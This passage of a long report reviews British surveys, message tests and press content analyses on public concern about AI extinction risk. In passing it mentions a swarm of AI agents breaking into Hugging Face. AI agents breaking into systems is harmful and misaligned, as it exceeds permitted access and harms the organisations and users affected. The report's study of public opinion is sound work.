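| Sex | Women 10 points more concerned than men | Elsey and Moss, 2024: men tended to name AI more often, but there may be no difference |
| Education | 63% of graduates concerned, 72% of non-graduates | Elsey and Moss: no clear difference |
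| Party | People leaving Labour more concerned than those staying | Elsey and Moss: Reform voters tended to name AI most, perhaps because of the survey's format |

The best-established general pattern is that women are more worried about AI than men. In the King's study, 18% of women agreed that AI is positive for humanity and 44% disagreed, compared with 30% and 35% of men. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* also found women more likely to see AI as a risk. In *UK Compass* the gap was widest on children's safety, at 14 points. But women did not name AI more often than men in the Rethink Priorities survey, which suggests that concern about extinction is not simply a stronger form of concern about AI, although too few people named AI for this to be a strong test.

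Younger people use AI far more than older people, but age has less effect on concern than this would suggest. In *UK Compass*, a majority of every age group was concerned. The youngest are less worried about some harms. DSIT found that 38% of people aged 16 to 19 were very concerned about harmful AI-generated content, compared with 57% of all adults.

The answers by ethnicity show how misleading a general question about AI can be. In *UK Compass*, 30% of ethnic minority respondents were excited about AI, against 17% of White British respondents. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) found that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public. Presumably many people like AI as a tool but dislike the idea of the police using it on them. Neither result shows how these groups feel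 about extinction.

Concern about AI does not divide simply between left and right. *UK Compass* sorted the public into six "mindsets" according to attitudes such as concern, excitement and trust. Among Pragmatic Sceptics, 81% were concerned about AI and 40% intended to vote Green. Among Disengaged Traditionalists, 83% were concerned and 40% intended to vote Reform. *UK Compass* says that anxiety about AI "is reshaping the electoral map", because voters leaving Labour are more anxious about it than those who stay. But people who have lost faith in the government may also distrust new technology, in which case they could leave Labour and worry about AI without either causing the other. *UK Compass* itself says that AI is not the only reason for the switching.

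### Does using AI calm people down?

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in October 2026 that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns, which are strongest about privacy and trust. It is unclear whether regular use reduces worry.

A YouGov poll of Americans that month shows why studies disagree about this. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* reports that 55% of people with at least one concern used AI weekly, almost as many as the 61% of people with no concerns. On that measure, use and worry are barely related. But 52% of weekly users thought AI's impact on society had been positive, compared with 6% of people who never used it. Regular users can have concerns about AI and still think it does more good than harm.

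British findings also vary with the measure. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found more concern about AI's impact among people who are digitally disengaged. But ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*, which covers a survey by the consultancy EY, reports that the most frequent users were the most concerned, at least about matters such as accountability and governance. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy, says in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* that "even the people who use it most are ambivalent".

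*UK Compass* goes further and argues for a "familiarity paradox", in which knowing about AI may make people more worried. Part of its evidence is that 60% have used an AI tool and 69% are concerned. These totals can't show whether users worry more than non-users, because they would fit any level of concern among users from just under half to 100%. The table of mindsets is more informative and seems to point the other way. In the three groups where over 80% had used AI, concern averages about 52%, weighted by group size, compared with about 84% in the other three. The Pragmatic Sceptics use AI heavily and still worry a great deal, but they are not typical of heavy users.

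The link between using AI and feeling better about it has at least three possible explanations: using it may reassure people, people who already like it may be the ones who start using it, or something else, such as age or education, may affect both. DSIT's figures make the third plausible. At least 75% of those under 45 had recently used generative AI, compared with 8% of those aged 85 and over, and 75% of graduates had, compared with 19% of people with no qualifications. A researcher could isolate the effect of use by giving a random half of a group of non-users an AI subscription and comparing both halves a few months later. Adjusting an ordinary survey for age and education would help, but it wouldn't show whether the optimism came before the use.

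Asking people directly about causes is not much more reliable. LBC reported that in Opinium's September 2026 poll, almost one in four people said they had cut down on AI or stopped using it because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. Among those aged 18 to 34, it was around a third. The warnings may have frightened young people more, but they also used AI more to begin with. In YouGov's survey the previous December, 37% of all adults said they had never used AI, so they had no use to cut. Some of those who did cut down may have been losing interest anyway and given the warnings as a respectable reason.

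Computing blames much of the public's fear on the heads of AI companies, who it says pushed the "doom narrative" to frighten investors into funding them. It treats the King's findings as a result of this. That might be partly true, but the King's study measured opinion once, in April 2026, and did not compare people who had heard the executives with people who hadn't. People could also have become afraid for their jobs without hearing a claim about extinction.

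### Testing eighteen messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about different AI risks against each other to find out which would move people. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to engage the public with AI risk, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI might cause extinction but argue that talking about it has not mobilised the public.

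They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025, recruited through five online panel providers, and weighted the answers by sex, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The study used 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

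The method is called maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across all respondents. A message's score rises when people pick it as most compelling and falls when they pick it as least compelling, so a message with equal numbers of each scores about zero. Asking people to choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where respondents give nearly everything a high mark.

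Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did very well, with the least variation between the three wordings. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, this was true "across all demographics", but in the detailed results existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six for people aged 18 to 24.

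The scores are relative, since somebody who found all 18 messages persuasive would still have had to pick a worst one in every set. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the extinction messages, which came last, had no effect, or that the jobs messages, which came first, had much. Nor did the researchers compare people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing, so the test cannot show whether such a message raises or lowers concern. Participants judged which messages would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but the researchers didn't check whether they acted. The researchers' own focus groups suggest that this matters, because participants cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

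Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The results seem to fit the third reason best. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, and the children's theme brought up teenage suicides in the focus groups, yet both did better than extinction by AI, which has no past case that people can picture. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these mechanisms in relation to AI.

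They also point to worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction", which rose around the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 but stayed low overall. The Bletchley Park summit had little effect. News reports of suicides linked to chatbots produced much larger peaks in searches for "AI suicide". These data end in September 2025 and are a crude measure, since someone can worry about a subject without searching for these terms.

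The British surveys give some reason to think that British people would rank the messages in the same way. Job losses worry most people in Britain too, and children's safety produces strong reactions. The Seismic Foundation had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain, in June 2025. Across all five, 60% were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But the message test had no British respondents. Its authors think American inflation and living costs probably raised the score for jobs, and the two deaths that their focus groups kept mentioning were of American boys.

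The test's date is probably a bigger problem than its having been run outside Britain. It was run in October 2025, before a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before a researcher resigned with a warning that tens of millions of people saw. Extinction may have seemed less abstract a year later. A British test with the same messages would be cheap. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to guess that messages about jobs and children work best in Britain, and slightly less safe to guess that messages about extinction work worst.

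*UK Compass* tested five policy messages in Britain, but they were on subjects such as copyright and protection for workers, so it doesn't fill the gap. Respondents moved a dial from 0 to 100 as they listened. The best messages named who was responsible, what was at stake and what should be done. Messages that offered hope but no concrete plan did well at first and then "collapsed on reflection", so first reactions shouldn't be trusted too much. If the same structure works for extinction, a campaigner would do better to name the companies and propose a law than to describe the end of the world. ControlAI does put extinction first, but usually when talking to lawmakers, whom neither test sampled.

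### The objection that extinction talk is a distraction

Some critics would be glad if extinction messages failed, because they think these messages draw attention away from people AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about the public discussion of risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

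The objection holds even if extinction is possible, because attention, research money and time in Parliament are limited and stories about the end of humanity draw an unfair share of them. One of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", which doesn't make it the greatest risk. The critics add that companies may welcome the subject because discussing humanity's future lets chief executives avoid questions about what their products are already doing.

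If this is right, hearing about extinction should make people care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that prediction in three experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, the website that Elsey and Moss also used. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

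Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to the subject rather than the writing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant the impact would be.

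The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large occurring by chance if the headlines had no effect, after correcting for testing many things at once. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted P |
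|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
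| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was modest, though it came from five headlines. Ratings of immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Even after reading about catastrophe, people still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential disaster, and more likely to do so.

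The main exception matters because it came from the only experiment with British participants. After reading about existential risk, people in the second experiment rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction objection predicts. The adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result. The third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. Its published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely among Americans at that time. Nobody repeated the test on Britons. Hoes and Gilardi report the two nationalities in the second experiment together, so we can't tell whether the British were more distractible than the Americans.

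The fall may just be an effect of comparison. Somebody who has just read about the end of humanity may give biased hiring software a lower mark for "impact" without caring less about it. The same participants rated immediate harms slightly higher for likelihood, though that could easily be chance. In the third experiment, people rated the impact of existential and immediate risks as roughly equal, which is hard to understand if they took existential risk to mean that everyone dies. Either many people didn't read the statements that way or the scale is a poor measure of how bad they thought the outcomes were.

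The capability question was also flawed, as the researchers recognised after the first experiment. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes what AI could do with what people expect it to do. The clearest increase in the results is on this question. That increase is good evidence that extinction headlines made the danger seem more real, but weaker evidence of how much more likely people thought it was.

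The experiments count against the strong version of the objection, that people who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about anything else. They also support measuring the two kinds of concern separately in surveys, because ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters in the statistical analysis. Hoes described the result in more cautious terms than the paper's title. In the university's announcement, carried in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

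### What five headlines cannot show

Participants took part only once and answered soon after reading, so the effect might have gone by the next morning. It might build up in someone who sees a similar headline every day for a month, as many Britons did in September 2026, or they might get bored and stop noticing. Multiplying the effect of five headlines to cover a month would therefore not give a sensible estimate. The 2024 participants were also paid to read invented versions of the news attentively, whereas Coxon's post reached people through friends, broadcasters and politicians, who added their own opinions on whether to believe him.

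The experiments show that messages can change opinions, but only after a small amount of exposure under artificial conditions. The surveys give a more realistic picture of the public but don't show what produced its opinions. Together they make it plausible that the warnings of 2026 raised fear of extinction in Britain, though they don't show by how much or whether the fear lasted. The rise in worry that YouGov reported in the week of the warnings doesn't resolve this, because other events that week may also have contributed.

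The distraction objection also has a version about institutions, which experiments on individual readers can't test. A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a select committee that spends its session on superintelligence can't spend the same session on biased hiring software, and a newspaper's front page has limited space. Testing this version would mean looking at what newspapers and legislators covered less when they began to cover extinction more.

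## Content analyses of the British press

Content analysis could show whether British newspapers dropped stories about AI's present harms to make room for stories about extinction, but no study so far has measured this. Some studies do show how common extinction stories were compared with reports of other AI risks, at least up to October 2024.

### How researchers turn articles into numbers

Researchers begin by choosing outlets, dates and search terms, and each choice affects the results. A search for "existential risk" misses an article that warns of AI wiping out humanity but never uses the phrase. A search that includes "driverless car" finds many articles in which extinction would never come up, so extinction appears in a smaller share of the coverage.

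Next, researchers write a codebook, which is a set of rules for sorting the articles. The rules have to cover awkward cases, such as an article about job losses with one sentence on extinction, or an interview with a scientist who thinks the idea is silly. Two people then usually sort the same batch separately to check that the rules are clear enough for them to agree.

The percentage of articles on which coders agree is a poor measure of reliability when the subject is rare. If two coders each pick 7 articles out of 100 at random and label them as being about extinction, they will still agree on about 87 of the 100, because both leave most articles unlabelled. Researchers therefore use measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the random coders would score about 0. Chance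 would produce about 13 disagreements in this example, so two coders who disagreed on 2 articles would score about 0.85 (1 − 2/13).

Few teams can read tens of thousands of articles, so larger studies use software for most of the sorting. One method is topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "jobs", "workers" and "automation", and a researcher decides what each group is about. Wang, Downey and Yang used it in *AI anxiety?* to compare nine newspapers in Britain, China and India. Another method is to give a language model the codebook and ask it to apply the labels.

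Researchers check the machine's labels against human ones on a small sample. Precision is the share of the machine's "extinction" labels that the humans agree with. Recall is the share of the humans' extinction cases that the machine finds. The F1 score combines the two (twice their product, divided by their sum), and a perfect score is 1.

### Before ChatGPT: an industry-led debate

Research on the British press usually starts from Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. It analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Most of the articles were prompted by industry, and companies supplied more of the sources than any other group. The outlets often repeated companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do. They presented AI as a competent answer to public problems,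 often without mentioning disagreement about its effects, and treated it mainly as a private commercial matter in which governments had little part.

These findings are dated, but they are a baseline for later studies. In 2018 an industry source was typically someone promoting a product. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction, so a newspaper could rely on industry just as heavily and print far more alarming stories.

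### The surge after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. It used 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that did not require a subscription, to reflect what ordinary readers saw. Removing duplicates and irrelevant pages left 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, with 49,120 sentences about it.

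The study's software labelled the kind of situation each sentence described. If a sentence described artists warning against AI-generated images, the software would record a warning, with the artists as the speaker. The study calls these situations "semantic frames", which are much narrower than what media researchers usually mean by "frames". This method can show more than a count of positive and negative words because it records who is doing what, but it skips any sentence that refers to AI only as "it" or "the technology".

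Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, from a level already high by past standards. It also focused more on experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, so the statement can explain almost none of the change. Earlier warnings might explain some of it. In March more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training certain AI systems, and in early May British papers reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about the risk. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the shift.

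Five of the 18 sites were British: the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mail*, the *Mirror* and the *Sun*. The web address used for the *Sun* belongs to its American edition, and the researchers ran all their searches from the United States. The main results combine the British sites with eight American and five Indian ones, so the tenfold rise does not describe British coverage alone, though the rise in Britain was probably similar.

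### How much coverage is about existential risk

The most detailed British figures come from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which compared online articles from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised each harm they reported and put it into one of seven categories. To check the categories, the researchers labelled 300 of the harms, and the model's average F1 score against their labels was 0.90.

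The British part of the sample has 2,114 articles from 18 sites, with about three harms per article. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one article can report several kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Share of British articles that report any harm |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks | 38.0% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.8% |
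| Discrimination and toxic content | 21.2% |
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 18.9% |
| Misinformation | 18.4% |
| Privacy and security | 15.4% |
| Human–computer interaction, such as over-reliance | 10.9% |

The 18.9% covers more than existential risk. The category includes AI that pursues goals of its own and AI with dangerous capabilities, but also systems that work badly and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. However, an article about terrorists using AI to make a weapon that could kill everyone would probably be counted as malicious use instead. The true share of articles about existential risk is likely to be well below 18.9%, but it can't be determined from the study.

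Allaham and colleagues also conclude that the British press treats malicious use as the most important category. Malicious use does have the most articles, but it leads socioeconomic harm by only 25 (804 to 779), and a few errors by the model could reverse the order.

A bigger weakness is that the *Guardian* supplied 38% of the British articles. The *Telegraph* supplied 14%, the *Independent* 11%, *The Times* 9% and the other 14 sites 28% between them. A national figure from such a sample can hide large differences between outlets. If 25% of the *Guardian*'s articles covered the safety category and only 15% of everyone else's did, the overall figure would be about 19%.

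A larger study by the same three researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looked at 27 countries over the same period and gave existential risk its own category. The category covers the end of the human race, loss of control over AI that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons, and AI that works against human interests. This is close to what campaigners mean by existential risk but somewhat broader, since the harm from a war can be terrible without being permanent.

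Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared about seven times as often, in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9%. Environmental risks, such as AI's use of energy and water, came last at 1.86%, about a quarter of the share for existential risk.

The full sample had 42,853 articles about AI, most of which reported no harm. Existential risk accounts for about 2.8% of all these articles, a smaller share than among those that reported harm. People can therefore make the press look obsessed with doom or complacent about it by choosing which share to quote.

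For Europe, the share was 9.0% of harm-reporting articles, tied with the Middle East for the highest of any region. The study doesn't give results by country, but it used only articles in English, so British papers probably make up much of the European group, and 9% is the best available guess for Britain. If European articles report harms about as often as those from other regions, that would be between 3% and 4% of all British coverage of AI.

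These numbers are less precise than they look. Two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly when they labelled 1,060 harms by hand (alpha 0.97), but GPT-4o matched their labels much less well, with an average F1 score of 0.60. The researchers therefore kept only the six categories, including existential risk, in which the model's recall was at least 0.70. In some categories precision was only in the low to mid-60s.

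The true share is roughly the reported share multiplied by precision and divided by recall. The reported 7.24% would therefore become 6.3% with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.75, or 9.3% with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.70. Existential risk would be a small minority of the coverage either way. The share of articles mainly about the subject must be smaller still, because an article counts if it reports even one existential harm among several others.

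British newspapers can also be pessimistic about AI without focusing on extinction. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* used content analysis and topic modelling to compare newspapers in Britain, the United States, China and India. The British and American papers were more dystopian, but their fears were mainly about job losses and misinformation. The Chinese and Indian papers emphasised technological leadership, economic growth and social progress.

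The study took its categories from work by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. Dihal explains in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* that the categories are based on a survey of 300 works and pair each hope with a fear. The hope of a life free of work, for example, goes with the fear of becoming redundant. Extinction belongs mostly to a different pair, the hope that AI will give people power over others and the fear that it will turn against them. The dystopian mood of the British press came largely from the fear of becoming redundant.

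The only study of a British broadcaster had similar results, though it is small. In *Media Representations of AI*, Leotescu (2026) sorted 60 written articles from the AI section of the BBC News website, published in December 2023 and January 2024. The largest topic was research and development with 23 articles, followed by particular AI tools (8), regulation (6) and jobs (5). Extinction was not among the major topics. Many articles described AI as useful, especially in hospitals and transport. Leotescu, the sole author, does not mention a second coder checking her work. Her sample also begins a month after the Bletchley Park summit, so it may miss the weeks in which the BBC wrote most about catastrophe.

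Only a rough count exists for the years before 2022. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog, Nerlich (2023) searched a newspaper database in June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found about 200 in British newspapers, the first from 2007. That is an average of about one a month across all the national and local papers in the database, although the articles were far from evenly spread. The search would have missed articles that said "extinction" or "existential threat" instead, and Nerlich describes her survey as only scratching the surface. The count is still fairly good evidence that the phrase was rare in British papers until recently.

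None of this supports the idea that extinction had crowded other AI risks out of the news by late 2024. Allaham and colleagues similarly conclude in their 27-country study that the press was more concerned with tangible, present risks than with public figures' statements about superintelligence. But shares of AI coverage are not enough to settle the matter. If total coverage of AI rises tenfold while extinction's share stays the same, readers see ten times as many articles about extinction, and those articles may have replaced stories about subjects other than AI.

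### Whom journalists quote

Industry's dominance among the sources is well established only for 2018. An older pattern, in which a few experts get most of the attention, may have lasted longer. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a study by Brennen and others of 30 years of coverage in Britain and the United States. In both countries, the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the media space given to such experts. Women made up 6% of the sample, and journalists favoured experts in industry over those at universities.

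Nerlich's survey names the few people who appeared in British stories about existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appeared from the start. The astronomer Martin Rees became prominent in 2012, when he helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which some tabloids called a centre for "Terminator studies". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk followed in 2014 and 2015, and Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

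Several of these people were famous for work outside AI. Rees and Hawking were cosmologists, and Musk ran a car company. Editors in 2015 were presumably more willing to print a warning from someone readers had heard of. By 2023 the best-known people giving warnings had built the technology themselves, which gave them more authority on it and, in Altman's case, a larger financial interest. Nerlich selected quotations rather than counting every source, so her account identifies prominent people without measuring how prominent each one was.

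The well-known names in her survey are nearly all men. Horváthová (2025) takes up this subject in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. The title strongly suggests a sceptical view of the extinction story. The dissertation uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people and ideas authority. This method can reveal assumptions that counting would miss, but it depends heavily on the analyst's judgement, and a student dissertation is weaker evidence than the larger studies.

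Ryazanov and colleagues found that experts and politicians became more prominent after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that companies lost some of their influence over the coverage. This is uncertain, because the word "expert" can describe someone a company employs. Classifying sources had become harder by 2026. For example, a coder reading about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic could reasonably classify him as an industry source, an independent expert or a campaigner.

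None of these studies measures how often British papers have quoted campaign groups such as ControlAI or PauseAI since 2023. Such a count would help in judging the groups' influence, but it would not show whether they had briefed reporters or put them in touch with the company insiders who were quoted.

Research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, summarised in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, questions whether journalists have simply passed on the industry's hype. They see coverage between June 2020 and September 2023 as a "technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI and journalists take part as well as report. The newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as unavoidable but its consequences as open. Magalhães argues that this sense of inevitability served the big technology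 companies because it left little room for people who wanted to resist AI altogether.

The three newspapers were the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil, so the study has no direct evidence about Britain. British campaigners who want superintelligence banned have to persuade people that it is avoidable, and coverage that presents AI as unstoppable would make that harder even if it also made people afraid.

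### Left-leaning and right-leaning titles

Brennen and Nielsen found that in 2018 right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics in their AI coverage, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. Extinction risk could fit either emphasis, because a right-leaning paper can treat it as a threat to national security and a left-leaning one as billionaires gambling with other people's lives.

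The difference seems to have been weaker after ChatGPT. Roe and Perkins analysed only the headlines of 671 items from the British press between January and May 2023 and, according to Allaham and colleagues, found no evidence of strong polarisation. This is weak evidence that the articles themselves were alike, because two newspapers can run almost the same headline on a warning from Hinton and then draw opposite lessons from it.

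The 27-country study used ratings of each outlet's politics from the website Media Bias Fact Check. In Europe, centre-left and centre-right outlets covered each kind of risk about equally often. Outlets further to the left covered legal and rights-related risks more than the others did, in 52.1% of their articles, but they supplied only 2.5% of the European sample. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%). In Oceania the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1%, but there were very few of them, and such small groups can give strange results.

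Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often left- and right-leaning British titles cover existential risk. The European and worldwide results make a large gap seem unlikely, at least up to late 2024.

American findings should be kept separate because they may not apply to the British press. In the American part of the six-country study, malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and socioeconomic harm in only 25.7%. When right-leaning outlets wrote about AI safety, they concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote more about systems that failed or were easy to trick. The British right may differ, because much of the American right's concern about misuse was that governments or companies would make AI "woke". That concern comes from an argument about free speech which may be less prominent in British papers. *Framing Generative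 AI* (2026) has the same limitation, because it examines whom elite American media quote on AI and hold responsible for ethical problems.

### What the counts leave out

The largest gap in these studies is recent coverage. Leotescu's study was published in 2026, but its BBC articles are from the winter of 2023–24, and the two studies by Allaham and colleagues stop in October 2024. No systematic study yet covers the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation or Andy Burnham's warning to MPs. The share of coverage about existential risk could easily have been several times higher in September 2026 than in any period studied so far.

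These studies cover almost no television or radio. Leotescu left out audio and video because she would have had to transcribe them, and other researchers probably did so for the same reason. People who never read about AI may still hear about it on the radio. Podcasts and social media are missing too, although Coxon's warning began as a post on X.

The 27-country study could retrieve only about 26% of the articles it had identified, and the six-country study only 17.5%, because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription or a login. This would skew the results if the missing articles differ from the others. For example, a paper that charges for its long investigations and gives away its short news stories would look shallower in the data than it does to its subscribers.

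Counting also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on the website's technology page, however many people read each. Even a widely read article may not change its readers' views. The share of Britons who told YouGov that AI made them think first of humanity's survival barely changed between May 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit, despite the press coverage in between.

To gauge readers' reactions, Leotescu looked at the comments under the BBC's articles. A piece on fears of a "deepfake general election" drew 1,756 comments, though several of the top ones were jokes about the Conservative Party. One on the International Monetary Fund's warning about jobs drew 900. An article in which the head of the chipmaker Nvidia expressed confidence in AI's safety drew 36, and in one of the most popular a reader worried that AI "might be our last failure". These numbers show which subjects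 people wanted to argue about, but not whether the articles changed their opinions.

A better test of influence would be to survey the same people about extinction before and after a burst of coverage, and record what they read, watched and heard in between. The analysis would still have to account for people choosing their own news, since someone already worried about AI is more likely to click on a story about it.

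## How newspapers and broadcasters covered four episodes

Reading a few news reports closely can reveal details that counting thousands would miss, such as whom a journalist relied on and how soon a doubter appeared, but it can't establish how common they were. The mix of outlets also varies by date. The examples from 2023 include the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mail*, *The Times* and several broadcasters. The only one from December 2025 is from City AM, a free business paper, and those from 2026 are mostly from the radio station LBC and the trade press. Some apparent changes over time may therefore be differences between outlets.

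### May 2023: the extinction statement

On 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, *The Times* had the headline "AI pioneers fear extinction", the *i* had "AI creators fear the extinction of humanity" and the *Mail* had "A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'", according to the BBC's *'Covid cover-up' and 'AI extinction fears'*. The *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and the *Mirror* led instead on a row about Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages from the pandemic.

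The *Mail* added that the threat was "as bad as nuclear war". Allen's report, *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'*, quoted nobody who used either phrase. British papers often put quotation marks in a headline to show that a claim is someone else's, but here the *Mail* had also exaggerated the claim. The statement said that extinction risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, which doesn't mean that the two dangers are equally great. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety, had exaggerated first, by heading their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

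The statement didn't explain how AI might kill everyone, so each outlet supplied its own explanation. *The Times*, as quoted in the World Socialist Movement's *Cooking the Books 1*, mentioned a superintelligent AI with interests different from ours that might "unwittingly destroy us". Allen wrote that the greater worry was a war set off by fake news, or new chemical weapons. She then discussed Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google sacked after he claimed its chatbot was sentient. A *Mail* reader could easily have concluded that the danger came from sentient chatbots. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* listed four scenarios from the Center's website, but three of them (destabilising misinformation, power in very few hands, and people growing dependent on machines) would not wipe out humanity.

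All three outlets quoted sceptics. The BBC said in its fourth sentence that others thought the fears overblown, and later quoted Yann LeCun and two other sceptics. Allen quoted two sceptics, both at the end. *The Times* quoted Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist, who said that talk of existential risk distracts from problems such as the erosion of democracy, which some chief executives "do not want to face".

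Few of these doubters explained what was wrong with the argument for extinction. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan came closest when he told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough. But David Krueger, a signatory whom Allen quoted, was talking about future AI, and neither report pointed out that both men could be right.

The outlets offered few remedies because the statement proposed none. The BBC mentioned OpenAI's idea of an international agency like the one for nuclear energy, and ended with Rishi Sunak saying that he wanted people "to be reassured". LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (2023) used an explainer from the PA news agency that began with the question "What is AI?", so readers were apparently learning what the technology was on the same day they learned that it might lead to human extinction.

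### November 2023: the Bletchley Park summit

By the time of the summit, the doubters had a famous spokesman in Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs. On the opening day, the *Guardian* reported his view that AI was in a "great hype cycle" (Milmo, Stacey and Farah, 2023, *Clegg likens AI uproar to 80s 'moral panic' over video games*). Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, noted that Clegg had also compared the alarm to past fears about bicycles and warned against regulating too early.

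The *Mail* set Clegg against Elon Musk the next day, according to the BBC's *Newspaper headlines* for 2 November. Both men represented technology companies. A *Telegraph* editorial found Clegg's comments unsurprising given his career after politics and complained of special pleading by technology companies at the summit, but it also asked whether people were over-reacting to AI.

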